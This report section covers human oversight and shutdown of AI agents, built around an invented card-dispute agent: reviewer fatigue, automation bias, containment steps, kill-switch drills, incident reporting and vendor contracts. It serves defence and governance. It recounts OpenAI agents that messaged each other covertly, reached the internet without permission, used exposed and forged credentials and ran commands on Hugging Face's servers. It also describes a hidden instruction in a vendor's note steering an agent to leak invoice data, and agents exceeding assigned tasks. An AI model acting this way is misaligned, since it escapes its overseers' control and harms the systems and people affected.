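When a monitor holds a letter or raises an alert, someone has to decide what to do. Several laws and supervisors call for a person to make that decision, and firms often cite that person as the reason an agent is safe. But a person improves the outcome only if they notice that something is wrong and can act on it, and the evidence on how often people notice is discouraging.

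### Forms of human oversight

The Financial Stability Board's June draft lists several forms of oversight, including a kill switch that halts an agent or reduces what it can do. The table shows how the other forms might apply to the dispute agent.

| Form | For the dispute agent (invented) | What it can catch | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop: a person approves each decision first | An employee approves a $900 refund | A single bad action, before it does harm | Accuracy matters more than speed |
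| AI-in-the-loop: AI watches, and people respond to its alerts | An employee reads the cases that a monitor flags | The kinds of harm that the monitor can recognise | There are too many cases for people to read |
| Human-on-the-loop: a person steps in periodically or when needed | An employee takes over when a customer becomes upset | Trouble that lasts long enough for somebody to react | Routine work with occasional exceptions |
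| Human-in-command: people decide how much autonomy the agent has | The head of card disputes lowers the $500 limit | Poor design and slow trends | Highly autonomous agents |
| Contestability: customers can appeal to a person | A customer challenges a refusal | Harm that the customer notices | Decisions that the firm can reverse |

Each form of oversight leaves gaps, so an issuer would probably combine them. Appeals reveal wrongful refusals, but a customer who receives $80 she is not owed has no reason to complain. An employee watching the agent live could rarely correct an individual case in time, because the letter goes out about six seconds after the refund. The head of card disputes can change a limit for all future cases but may never learn about today's misdirected letter.

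*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. In the simplest form of oversight, a person takes over where the AI reaches its limits, as when an employee handles the dispute of a widow who cannot pass the cardholder's identity check. Detecting the AI's errors is harder, and it is harder still for the person and the AI to perform better together than either would alone. The dispute agent's reviewers mostly have to detect errors, often without any sign of which cases are wrong.

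### The case for relying on people

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that somebody has to judge an agent's actions while it runs, because nobody can test in advance everything it might do.

Human reviewers can also use facts the software lacks. They may know about a postal strike, or phone a merchant whose evidence looks odd. They can also consider whether a refusal is fair. Gaube and colleagues note that many fields increasingly regard human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard.

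Automated substitutes for human approval also make mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an AI check that can approve actions by Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in place of the user. The check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user intended. Anthropic warned that the check could not simply replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

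Some evidence suggests that professionals keep their own judgement. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial that compared the clinical notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with the notes of those who did not. It found no detectable difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The physicians apparently did not just copy the chatbot, although the comparison does not show whether they would have caught a wrong assessment.

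### The case that review becomes a formality

All this assumes that reviewers look carefully, and a stream of approval requests discourages that. Anthropic earlier reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of requests to run a command or change a file. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August.

The August article also describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received a request to approve a clearly dangerous command partway through a session with the agent. Only 143 (13.6%) refused, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

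Fatigue explains only part of the problem, because most testers approved the command even when fresh. Adding their review to the automated check would have achieved little, since they refused only six commands that the check allowed. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result because it was making the check the default in its product. The testers also had no project of their own to protect. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Employees whose main job is to review refunds might do better than the testers, but a firm would have to measure this.

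Experts are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The product did not exist, so the experiment does not show how often AI advice causes mistakes in a clinic.

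*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes another simulation, with 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below the baseline. The review also reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to check.

Bankers did no better at resisting biased advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with an AI's help. The participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025), summarizing the experiment, reports that the fair AI reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it. If the dispute agent refused more claims from one group of customers, the issuer could not count on its reviewers to notice.

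Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents also erodes the skills that supervision requires. Bainbridge observed in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operators are to take over when it fails, and they apply this to agents. A reviewer who joined the issuer after it introduced the agent may never have investigated a dispute herself. Mitchell and colleagues' position paper draws heavily on research into other kinds of automation, so it makes the decline plausible but does not show how fast it happens. People may not notice the decline in themselves. In the 12-person study that opens *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users were often unaware of their lapses in oversight.

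People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with no approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but many interruptions had nothing to do with safety (17% were because the agent was slow or doing too much), and the data do not show how many harmful actions users missed.

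People seem to oversee agents worst when they approve long runs of similar small steps. Anthropic reports that the Claude Code users who accepted 97% of permission requests rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Plans may be wrong more often than single commands, but they also give people something they can judge.

### Fieldwork in a biology laboratory

In July 2026 the research institute Data & Society published *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study of how people oversee agents in practice. In it, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that a person in the loop is little use unless she knows what the agent can and cannot do, sees enough of its work, has real control over it and can intervene in time. Developers mostly provide ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and approval requests, partly because these are easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

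Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, observing meetings and talking to the researchers. The laboratory's team was testing whether agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, could do ordinary research tasks by methods that scientists would accept. It ran the agents on set tasks and then examined their outputs, traces and failures.

Auditing an agent's steps afterwards can reveal errors that a check of its output would miss. In one task, the agent had to compare the average speed of a group of fruit flies with a light on and with it off. Its answer was within the permitted margin, but the team examined its steps and found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The dispute agent could likewise refuse a claim correctly after reading somebody else's delivery evidence, and a reviewer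 would discover this only by opening the evidence.

Such audits are laborious. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

Real-time monitoring is harder still, because the agent keeps working while a person tries to understand it. They recommend showing that person a few signs of failure instead of everything the agent does. For example, the project's lead researcher used a plot of the left and right front legs to check an analysis of walking flies. A walking fly's legs alternate, so if the two lines did not, something had gone wrong. But the plot could not reveal every error. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that overlooked this could attach every label to the wrong video frame while the plot still looked right.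 The issuer could show its reviewers the name on the delivery evidence next to the customer's name, and use a program to check for errors that people cannot see.

Steering means setting an agent's instructions and limits before it starts. The team debated how much to specify, because brief instructions left the agent to make its own assumptions and detailed ones risked giving away the solution the test was meant to draw out. A firm that is not running a test can give more detail, but someone with expertise has to write the instructions, and they can't cover every case.

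The fieldwork covers one laboratory and doesn't measure how often its scientists missed errors. The scientists had expertise and time to investigate, so review could well be harder at a card issuer. Developers seem to use a similar mix of practices. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that their oversight began before the agent started work, with limits and joint planning, and continued through monitoring and later review.

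Passi and Singh also warn that reviewers can become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had no real power to prevent. A firm can unintentionally put reviewers in this position by giving them too many cases.

### How many reviewers the dispute agent needs

Suppose it takes six minutes to review a dispute properly, and a reviewer can do seven hours of this in a shift.

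| What people review (invented example) | Time for each case | Total time a day | Reviewers on duty each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of cases (200) | 6 minutes | 20 hours | About 3 |
| All 2,000 cases | 6 minutes | 200 hours | About 29 |
| All 2,000 cases, with only three reviewers | 38 seconds | 21 hours | 3 |

Because the agent runs every day and employees have days off, the issuer would need to employ four or five people to keep three on duty, and about 41 to keep 29 on duty.

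At $40 an hour per reviewer, 29 eight-hour shifts cost about $9,300 a day. With two harmful cases a day, as in the earlier monitoring example, the issuer would pay over $4,600 to catch each one, even if the reviewers caught both. That is far too much to prevent a wrong $80 refund, but it might be reasonable to prevent a letter that puts someone in danger.

If three people had to formally approve the decisions in all 2,000 cases, each would have 38 seconds per case. A reviewer could read the agent's summary in that time but could hardly compare it with the merchant's evidence and the disputes policy. Manheim and Homewood describe people in jobs like this as giving an automated process a veneer of human oversight.

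The three reviewers could catch many more harmful cases if the issuer chose some of their cases instead of picking them all at random. A random tenth of all cases would include a harmful one only about once every five days. The 22 cases that the earlier example's monitor flags on an average day include 1.8 harmful ones, and reviewing them takes just over two hours. Approving the day's 20 refunds above $500, at ten minutes each, takes a little over three hours. The remaining time is enough to review about 150 random cases, which the issuer still needs to find mistakes the monitor misses.

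### Making review work

AI companies accept that people cannot usefully approve every action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft would send only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people, and that Anthropic and Perplexity consider approval fatigue a core vulnerability. Google DeepMind expects some attackers to cause that fatigue on purpose. For example, a dishonest merchant might fill its evidence with harmless oddities that trigger reviews until staff approve its cases without careful review.

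Asking for approval less often does not by itself improve people's decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned tasks.

| How people supervised the agent in Yan's experiment | Requests each person saw | Excessive actions approved when asked |
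|---|---|---|
| They approved every action | 18 | 40% |
| A model cleared some actions and referred the rest | 10 | 46% |
| They set rules in advance to allow, ask or never allow | 10.9 on average | 67% |

The people in the last group set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which only postponed the decision. Yan recruited some of them separately, so comparisons with this group are weaker. Not every approval was a mistake. Most people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to, and some may have welcomed the call. But about a third of those who approved every action also let it read private messages. The exercise took about 11 minutes, which is too short to show how much reducing requests would help over a working day. An issuer should still settle what it can in advance. If the dispute agent should never change an address, forbidding it by rule is safer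 than asking a busy employee each time.

Reviewers do better when they can see what an action will lead to. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless on their own. In its example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks fine because the recipient is approved and the file has an ordinary name. In the experiment, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, on one of four screens.

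| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restrictions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

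The last screen quoted the user's restriction, identified the exact file, its contents, recipient and destination, and linked to the steps that proved these details. Most of the improvement came from adding information. The extra gain from arranging it better could be due to chance, since only 20 people used each screen.

People who had the log approved a third of the unsafe requests, though they took about as long over each request as three reviewers could spend on each of the 2,000 disputes. Trained reviewers might do better, since these people had no such training. But half of the requests they saw were unsafe, while a reviewer of disputes might see one harmful case in 1,000 and have much more reason to relax.

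For a $900 refund, the issuer's screen could show a warning that the delivery evidence names a different customer, with the evidence beside it. As with a monitor, those facts should come from the issuer's own records, not from the agent's summary. The program that selects the facts can miss problems. In a separate test, the monitor Hossain and colleagues built to supply such warnings detected 89% of violations. For important decisions, Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation. This takes longer, but it stops the recommendation from shaping their first impression.

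A reviewer must also be free to refuse. The Financial Stability Board's draft describes meaningful oversight as giving people enough "ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". An issuer that pays reviewers by the number of cases they clear gives them an incentive to approve. Requiring a written explanation for a refusal but only a single click for an approval creates a smaller incentive to approve. Passi and Singh want firms to specify who can halt an agent, make it redo its work or contest its output. They also want firms to treat these responsibilities as part of the job rather than an extra duty.

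The board suggests that a firm might require two people to approve transactions above a certain value. If each person independently missed a quarter of the bad requests, both would miss about 6%. The figure would be higher if the second person could see that the first had approved.

### Telling whether reviewers are paying attention

A 97% approval rate does not prove that reviewers are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. With two harmful cases among the dispute agent's 2,000, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%, and someone who approved everything without looking would approve 100%. A reviewer who handled 70 random cases a day would see a harmful one about every 14 working days, so distinguishing the two by approval rate would take months. When reviewers approve nearly everything, they are changing very few outcomes, and the issuer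 needs other evidence that they would refuse a harmful case.

Planted errors can measure how often reviewers catch mistakes, as they do for a monitor. The issuer could add one to each reviewer's queue every day and make sure that approving it sends no letter and moves no money. Three reviewers would produce 60 results in 20 working days. If they caught 54 of the 60 errors, the team's true catch rate would probably be between 80% and 96%. A single reviewer who caught 18 of 20 could have a true rate anywhere from 68% to 99%, which is too uncertain a basis for ranking or disciplining her.

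Review times can give an earlier warning. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work is more complex. They would also track how often reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. If a reviewer used to open the delivery evidence in most cases and now rarely does, she may have stopped checking or may have learned to recognise the easy cases. Planted errors would help show which. The Financial Stability Board's draft also recommends investigating patterns of refusals, because people who constantly overrule an agent may have found it unsuited to the task.

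Any of these measures can distort the work. If the issuer required at least six minutes per case, some reviewers would leave the file open while they did something else. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that this kind of tracking is workplace surveillance.

A reviewer who starts missing planted errors may need a break, different work or more training. Regular practice without the AI could also help, such as each reviewer investigating a few disputes from scratch every week. If most of the team misses the same fault, the screen or the workload is a more likely cause. If they still miss it after the issuer improves both, the issuer should stop counting their approval as a safeguard against that fault, and either block the action automatically or remove the tool that makes it possible.

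## Stopping an agent and repairing the damage

Removing a tool is one of the milder ways to contain an agent. If a firm's only kill switch turns everything off, staff will hesitate to use it, because a false alarm would stop every customer's case. If they can also take smaller steps, they can act on weaker evidence.

### Degrees of containment

Suppose the dispute agent has the fault from the earlier example, which adds 30 wrong $80 refunds an hour and costs $2,400 an hour.

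| Step (invented example) | What changes | Harm that continues | Who can trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the agent | It handles 20 cases an hour, down from 100 | Wrong refunds, at $480 an hour | A program |
| Remove one permission | It loses the refund tool | Wrong refusals and letters | A program |
| Switch to read-only | It reads cases and drafts decisions for staff | Bad drafts that staff accept | A program or any reviewer |
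| Hand cases to people | It finishes its open case and gets no more | One more bad case, then slower decisions | The owner or a deputy |
| Stop it altogether | It loses all access at once, even in the middle of a case | The effects of what it has already done | The owner or a deputy |

The right step depends on the fault. Withdrawing the refund tool would end this fault but would not stop letters going to the wrong address. Slowing the agent helps only if the issuer can tolerate a few more bad actions while it investigates. If the fault began after a change of model or prompt, the issuer can return to the earlier version, but it should first be fairly sure that the change was the cause. Knight Capital's engineers, for example, made the firm's losses worse by removing new code from servers that were working correctly.

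*Agentic Accountability* (Bahidika, 2026) distinguishes circuit breakers, which trip automatically after repeated failures or a breached limit, from kill switches, which people operate. People are most useful when something is clearly wrong but nobody yet understands what. A program is better when the trigger is a plain fact, such as a total above a cap, and a mistaken trigger does little harm. Withdrawing the refund tool meets both conditions, since a mistake would at worst make some customers wait longer for an $80 refund. A full stop interrupts the whole service, so a person should normally make that decision, unless the harm grows too fast for anyone to react, as it can in trading.

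Restarting should be harder than stopping. The owner should need the agreement of a second person who has seen an explanation of the fault.

### Stopping first or checking first

At OpenAI, an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI published this rule in two posts in August, before The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) described it in September alongside a letter from the company to Congress.

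Staff who are still unsure after 30 minutes have to stop the agent. Under the opposite rule, it would keep running until somebody proved there was a fault. A card issuer should copy this default, which matters more than the half hour, and choose its own time limit. OpenAI also allows itself up to 30 minutes to issue the alert after its monitoring detects the activity, so a pause could come an hour after detection. In that hour, the dispute agent would handle 100 cases and lose $2,400. The issuer could avoid most of the loss by withdrawing the refund tool as soon as the alert arrives and checking afterwards.

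OpenAI adopted the rule after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's account, shows how long the company took to stop the tests after the first signs of trouble. In late May, a team at the company saw agents leaving each other messages on an internal server and reaching the internet without permission. Security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, but the tests continued each time, as Representative Greg Casar (2026) complained in a letter to the company. After the second alert, staff blocked one route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server, then resumed the tests before they understood what the agents had been doing. By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board, and on 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI did not begin stopping the tests until 19 July.

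OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But people had noticed warning signs weeks earlier and had not stopped the agents permanently. The company has since set clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, and it aims eventually to shut down runs in severe cases without human involvement. It told Congress in a letter that engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026).

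### The cost of a false stop

Automatic stops are fast, but some of them will be mistaken. As a rough guide, a firm should stop first and check afterwards if:

Chance that the alert is real × hourly damage if it is real > hourly cost of stopping

Stopping the dispute agent would cost $400 an hour if staff took over all 100 of its hourly cases, at six minutes a case and $40 an hour. The fault costs $2,400 an hour, so stopping first makes sense if the alert has more than about a 17% chance of being real. A jump from 50 refunds an hour to 80 is almost certainly real. An alert with an 8% chance of being real, like those from the monitor in the earlier example, would justify holding one case but not stopping the agent.

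The formula omits harm that can't sensibly be priced, such as the harm from a misdirected letter. It also assumes that the issuer has ten reviewers available. With three on duty, 70 cases an hour would have to wait. The delay hardly matters for card disputes, because the law allows weeks to resolve them.

In other services, the main harm from stopping an agent is delay. If a hospital uses an agent to pass urgent test results to doctors, a false stop could delay treatment, so the stop mechanism has to redirect the results to a nurse immediately. If a bank stops an agent that screens payments for fraud, it has to either hold everyone's payments, including wages, or let them through unscreened. The bank should make that choice in advance, because the person who answers an alert at 3 a.m. has little time to consider it.

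### The order of a full stop

Closing the agent's program may leave refunds in a payment queue and other copies of the agent at work. Software that keeps programs running may also restart it automatically. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who use its models, warns that stopping a request does not undo earlier actions. Even an alert marked as "paused" does not confirm that the agent has stopped. The issuer should therefore work through five steps:

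1. **Revoke the agent's credentials** in every system that accepts them, and block new ones. Some credentials keep working until they expire unless the receiving system checks for revocation at each call.
2. **Cancel queued actions**, such as refunds awaiting the next payment run and letters awaiting dispatch.
3. **Halt everything the agent started**, including other agents and scheduled tasks, along with any other copies that share the fault. Turn off automatic restarts and retries.
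4. **Preserve the trace** before anyone repairs anything.
5. **Find half-finished cases** and assign each one to a person.

Revoking credentials comes first because it takes effect within seconds, whatever the program does next, and destroys no evidence. The program can keep running harmlessly while staff copy its memory. Repairs can destroy evidence, as when OpenAI rebuilt its server in July and also wiped the agents' message board.

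Revoking an agent's credentials may not stop it if it can obtain others. OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face credentials that their owners had accidentally exposed online, and later forged administrator credentials for one of OpenAI's own systems. Stopping an agent that can run code therefore also requires cutting its network connection. The dispute agent has only its dozen tools, so revocation should be enough.

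Stopping an agent that works on one case at a time leaves at most one case half-finished, but that case is easy to mishandle. Each case takes 36 seconds, including six seconds between the refund decision and the letter, so about one stop in six leaves a customer unaware of a decision that has already been made. If the log holds only the first of a refund's two entries, staff should check the refund system's ledger before paying the refund.

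### Undoing what can be undone

A fault that lasted half an hour would have touched 50 cases. Reviewing them all would take five hours, cost $200, and uncover 15 wrong refunds worth $1,200.

The issuer can reverse each of these refunds with a compensating transaction, a new entry that cancels the effect of an earlier one. Here, the issuer would charge $80 to the customer's account. The original refund stays in the ledger, so an auditor can see both entries. If the issuer has already reclaimed the $80 from the merchant, it needs another compensating entry to pay the merchant back.

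Reversals can also cause harm. An unexpected charge might push a customer over her credit limit, and the issuer may decide to let some people keep money they received by mistake. A person should approve the list of reversals before the system makes them, and each reversal should include its case number so that the system can reject duplicates.

The issuer can reverse a wrongful refusal if it finds it in time. Staff can reopen the case, pay the refund and cancel any interest the customer should not have owed. These customers need to hear from the issuer sooner than those who received too much, because they may have given up on money they are entitled to.

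The issuer cannot take back a letter after sending it, but it can ask the recipient to destroy it. Before doing so, the issuer should warn the customer whose details the letter disclosed, by telephone if she could be in danger. The agent should not write or send any of these messages until the issuer understands the fault.

Some irreversible actions become reversible if the firm delays them. Bahidika recommends staging changes for later confirmation and marking records as deleted before erasing them. The card issuer could hold every letter for 20 minutes, which no customer would notice. At any moment, about 33 letters would be waiting. If staff cleared the queue 15 minutes after an alert, they would recover every letter written since the alert or in the five minutes before it.

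### A process that staff can still run

While the agent is off, people have to decide disputes without it. They need their own access to the case system, a current copy of the policy, and recent practice at deciding disputes. The fallback should also not depend on the failed model, which rules out a second agent built on it.

Three reviewers can decide about 210 of the 2,000 cases that arrive each day. A stop of a few hours is still manageable, because the agent normally works 20 hours a day and, once restarted, can use the other four to clear up to 400 extra cases.

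A long stop could make the issuer miss legal deadlines. If the agent never came back and the issuer added no staff, a customer who filed on the tenth day of the stop would wait about 85 days for a decision, and anyone who filed later would wait longer than the 90 days Regulation Z allows. The issuer therefore has about ten days to repair the agent, return to an earlier version or add staff. It should also decide cases in order of their legal deadlines and send acknowledgements with a simple program that does not use the agent.

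### A stop drill

Morrison Foerster reports that the OCC's framework suggests testing continuity, recovery and remediation as well as suspension. The Financial Stability Board recommended in its June draft that firms include AI scenarios in their tests and exercises. Neither document sets a pass mark, so the issuer has to choose its own.

In this hypothetical drill, a tester runs a faulty copy of the dispute agent on test accounts in the live systems. Timing starts when the alert goes off.

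| Step | Time limit | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| A program withdraws the refund tool | 10 seconds | No later test refund succeeds |
| The deputy on call answers | 5 minutes | She has the authority to stop the agent |
| Staff revoke the credentials on her order | 10 minutes | Every system rejects the agent's next call |
| Staff cancel queued actions | 15 minutes | No test letter written since the alert goes out |
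| Staff halt other copies and scheduled tasks | 20 minutes | The systems receive no calls in the next ten minutes |
| Staff copy the trace | 30 minutes | The copy matches the log's hashes |
| Staff list half-finished cases | 45 minutes | The list includes all five that the tester planted |
| A reviewer decides a dispute without the agent | 60 minutes | The decision and its reasons are correct |

The issuer passes only if it meets every limit. If it misses one, it should fix the cause and repeat the drill within a week. Some drills should be unannounced and held at night, when the owner is asleep, because they can reveal problems such as a deputy's expired password.

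Passing four drills a year is weak evidence that the switch works. A switch that fails half the time has a 6% chance of passing all four. A program can test revocation every morning, alongside the daily test of the inline checks. As with planted cases, 60 successes in a row would put the failure rate below about 5%. The daily test doesn't measure how quickly people respond, so the issuer still needs the full drill.

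### Reporting an incident

In the EU, a financial firm has to report a major incident in its computer systems under DORA. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) defines "major". The incident must affect a critical service, which includes any financial service that requires authorisation. It must also cross at least two thresholds, unless it involves certain malicious break-ins, for which one is enough. The thresholds include:

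- more than 10% of the clients who use the service, or more than 100,000 of them
- more than 10% of the service's usual daily transactions
- a duration of more than 24 hours, or more than two hours of downtime in systems that support critical functions
- repeated complaints from different clients, or coverage in the media

The half-hour fault with 15 wrong refunds would probably not qualify, but a mistaken stop might, even though it caused no wrong payment. If the agent were off for four hours and nobody took over, the stop would delay a fifth of the day's refunds. It would also exceed the limit on downtime, which is counted until the firm has delivered the delayed service. A supervisor might not count a deliberate precaution as an incident, but the question would be less likely to arise if the firm had a working fallback.

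Small incidents with the same apparent cause also count as one major incident if they occur at least twice within six months and together meet the criteria. Most firms have to check for this every month, which is useful with agents because an agent can repeat the same small mistake indefinitely.

The deadlines come from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025).

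| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Initial notification | 4 hours after the firm classifies the incident as major, and at most 24 hours after it becomes aware of it |
| Intermediate report | 72 hours after the initial notification, even if nothing has changed |
| Final report, with root causes and costs | One month after the latest intermediate report |

If an issuer noticed a fault at 10 a.m. on Monday and classified it as major at 3 p.m., it would have until 7 p.m. to notify its supervisor. If it instead classified the fault at 9 a.m. on Tuesday, it would have only until 10 a.m., 24 hours after noticing the fault. A firm that takes more than 24 hours to classify an incident as major has four hours from the classification.

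These reports do not replace those required by data protection law. A European issuer whose agent sent a customer's details to a stranger may have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours, even if the incident is far too small to report under DORA.

American health care rules allow more time. If a hospital's agent sends patients' records to the wrong people, HIPAA generally requires the hospital to tell the patients without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovering the breach. If the breach affects 500 or more people, the hospital must also notify the federal health department within the same period. The legal deadline is a poor target, because a patient whose address has reached a dangerous person needs to know the same day.

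### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives about shutting down AI, would apply to systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It would cover only companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A card issuer that uses an agent for its own disputes would not be covered, but the company that supplies the model might be.

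The Department of Homeland Security would require covered companies to be able to stop their systems and to report serious incidents within 15 days. When writing the rules, it would consider graded measures similar to the issuer's, from slowing a system or disabling one capability to moving users to a backup or an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. After an incident, the department could order a shutdown, and defying it could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

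The bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced it in July with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, and wants it passed before the current Congress ends in early January. Otherwise its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Giella's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026) notes that Democrats will then control both houses and that President Trump has threatened to veto their legislation, but that AI is one of the few subjects with support in both parties.

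The bill has a gap as well, because it excludes incidents during structured testing, and the Hugging Face break-in began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

The bill could still affect the card issuer indirectly. If the department ordered a supplier to shut down the model behind the dispute agent, the supplier would have to notify its users as far as practicable, and an appeal to the department would not suspend the order. The issuer might have to switch to its fallback process the same day, even if its own agent had been working properly.

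## Handling agents run by vendors and customers

The card issuer can hold the dispute agent's refunds, copy its trace and withdraw its tools because the issuer runs the program around the model, even though it rents the model. If a vendor runs the whole agent, the issuer can see and control less of it. If a customer runs the agent, the issuer may not know that it is dealing with one.

| Who runs the agent | What the issuer sees | What the issuer can stop |
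|---|---|---|
| The issuer, with a rented model | Every tool call and all the text that goes in and out of the model | Any tool call, before it takes effect |
| A vendor | Requests that reach the issuer's own systems, and whatever the vendor shares | Requests to the issuer's own systems |
| A customer | A login and the actions that follow it | The login or the payment, if the issuer recognises the agent |

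The issuer still has the same duties. Under US regulators' 2023 guidance on outside suppliers, a bank remains responsible for work a supplier does for it, and the OCC's framework for examiners also covers external agents.

### When a vendor runs the agent

Large banks are adopting vendors' agents. American Banker's *Wells Fargo plans to unleash Google's agentic AI bank-wide* describes the bank's plan to give Google's agents to its staff. Few other banks had gone that far when the article appeared, though many had given employees models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

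If the card issuer replaced its dispute agent with a vendor's disputes service, the vendor would choose the model, write the prompt and run the loop on its own servers. Merchants might send their delivery evidence straight to the vendor. If the agent then refused a claim because of somebody else's evidence, the issuer would see the refusal but not the cause. The vendor could also change the agent's decisions overnight by changing the model.

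The issuer can recover much of its control through design. The vendor's agent still has to issue refunds through the issuer's system, so the $500 limit and the hourly cap work as before, whatever happens on the vendor's servers. If the vendor sends letters through its own mail service, the issuer cannot hold them, so it should insist that the vendor use the issuer's mail service. If the vendor hosts the refund system as well as the agent, the issuer has only the contract to rely on.

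### What to secure in the contract

One of the Financial Stability Board's 12 practices deals with suppliers, covering performance, transparency, data quality, the supply chain, concentration and business continuity. DORA goes further for EU firms. If a supplier supports a critical function, the contract must give the firm rights to inspect and audit the supplier and provide for a transition period when the contract ends.

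Notice should cover changes to the prompt, the tools and the reference documents as well as the model, since any of these changes can alter a decision. The issuer might ask for 30 days' notice and the right to stay on the old version while it tests the new one. Urgent security fixes need an exception that allows same-day notice.

The issuer then has to use that time to test the new version. Suppose it keeps 1,000 old disputes whose correct answers it knows, and the current version gets 30 of them wrong while the new one gets 45 wrong. Because both versions decided the same cases, only those where they disagree help show which is more accurate. If the new version got 25 cases wrong that the current one got right, and corrected 10, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time if the two were equally accurate. At 2,000 disputes a day, the update would add about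 30 wrong decisions daily, and the issuer would have good reason to refuse it.

A vendor that has promised notice of changes may still forget to mention one, or think it too small to count. To catch such changes, the issuer can run the same 50 test disputes every morning, choosing ones that the agent normally decides the same way each time. If an update altered 5% of such decisions, the test would have a 92% chance of showing at least one change.

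Access to logs is likely to be the hardest term to negotiate. A vendor may treat its prompt as a trade secret, and its logs may mix several clients' data. The issuer can do without the prompt's wording if it gets the version number, the evidence the agent read, every tool call and the case number. It needs these records within minutes for monitoring, and it needs access to them for years afterwards, even after the contract has ended, to answer a complaint.

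The issuer should also be able to stop the agent without relying on the vendor, whose stop button may fail and whose staff may not answer the phone. If the issuer grants the credentials that the agent uses in the issuer's systems, it can revoke them itself. The vendor may still hold customers' data after the credentials are revoked, so the contract should require it to stop processing the data and return it.

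A substitute agent takes preparation. The issuer's own staff can cover a short gap, but after about ten days the backlog of disputes starts to threaten legal deadlines, and few firms could choose, connect and test a new agent that quickly. The issuer can prepare more cheaply by keeping its test disputes, policies and tool descriptions in a form that another vendor could use, and trying a second agent on them once or twice a year.

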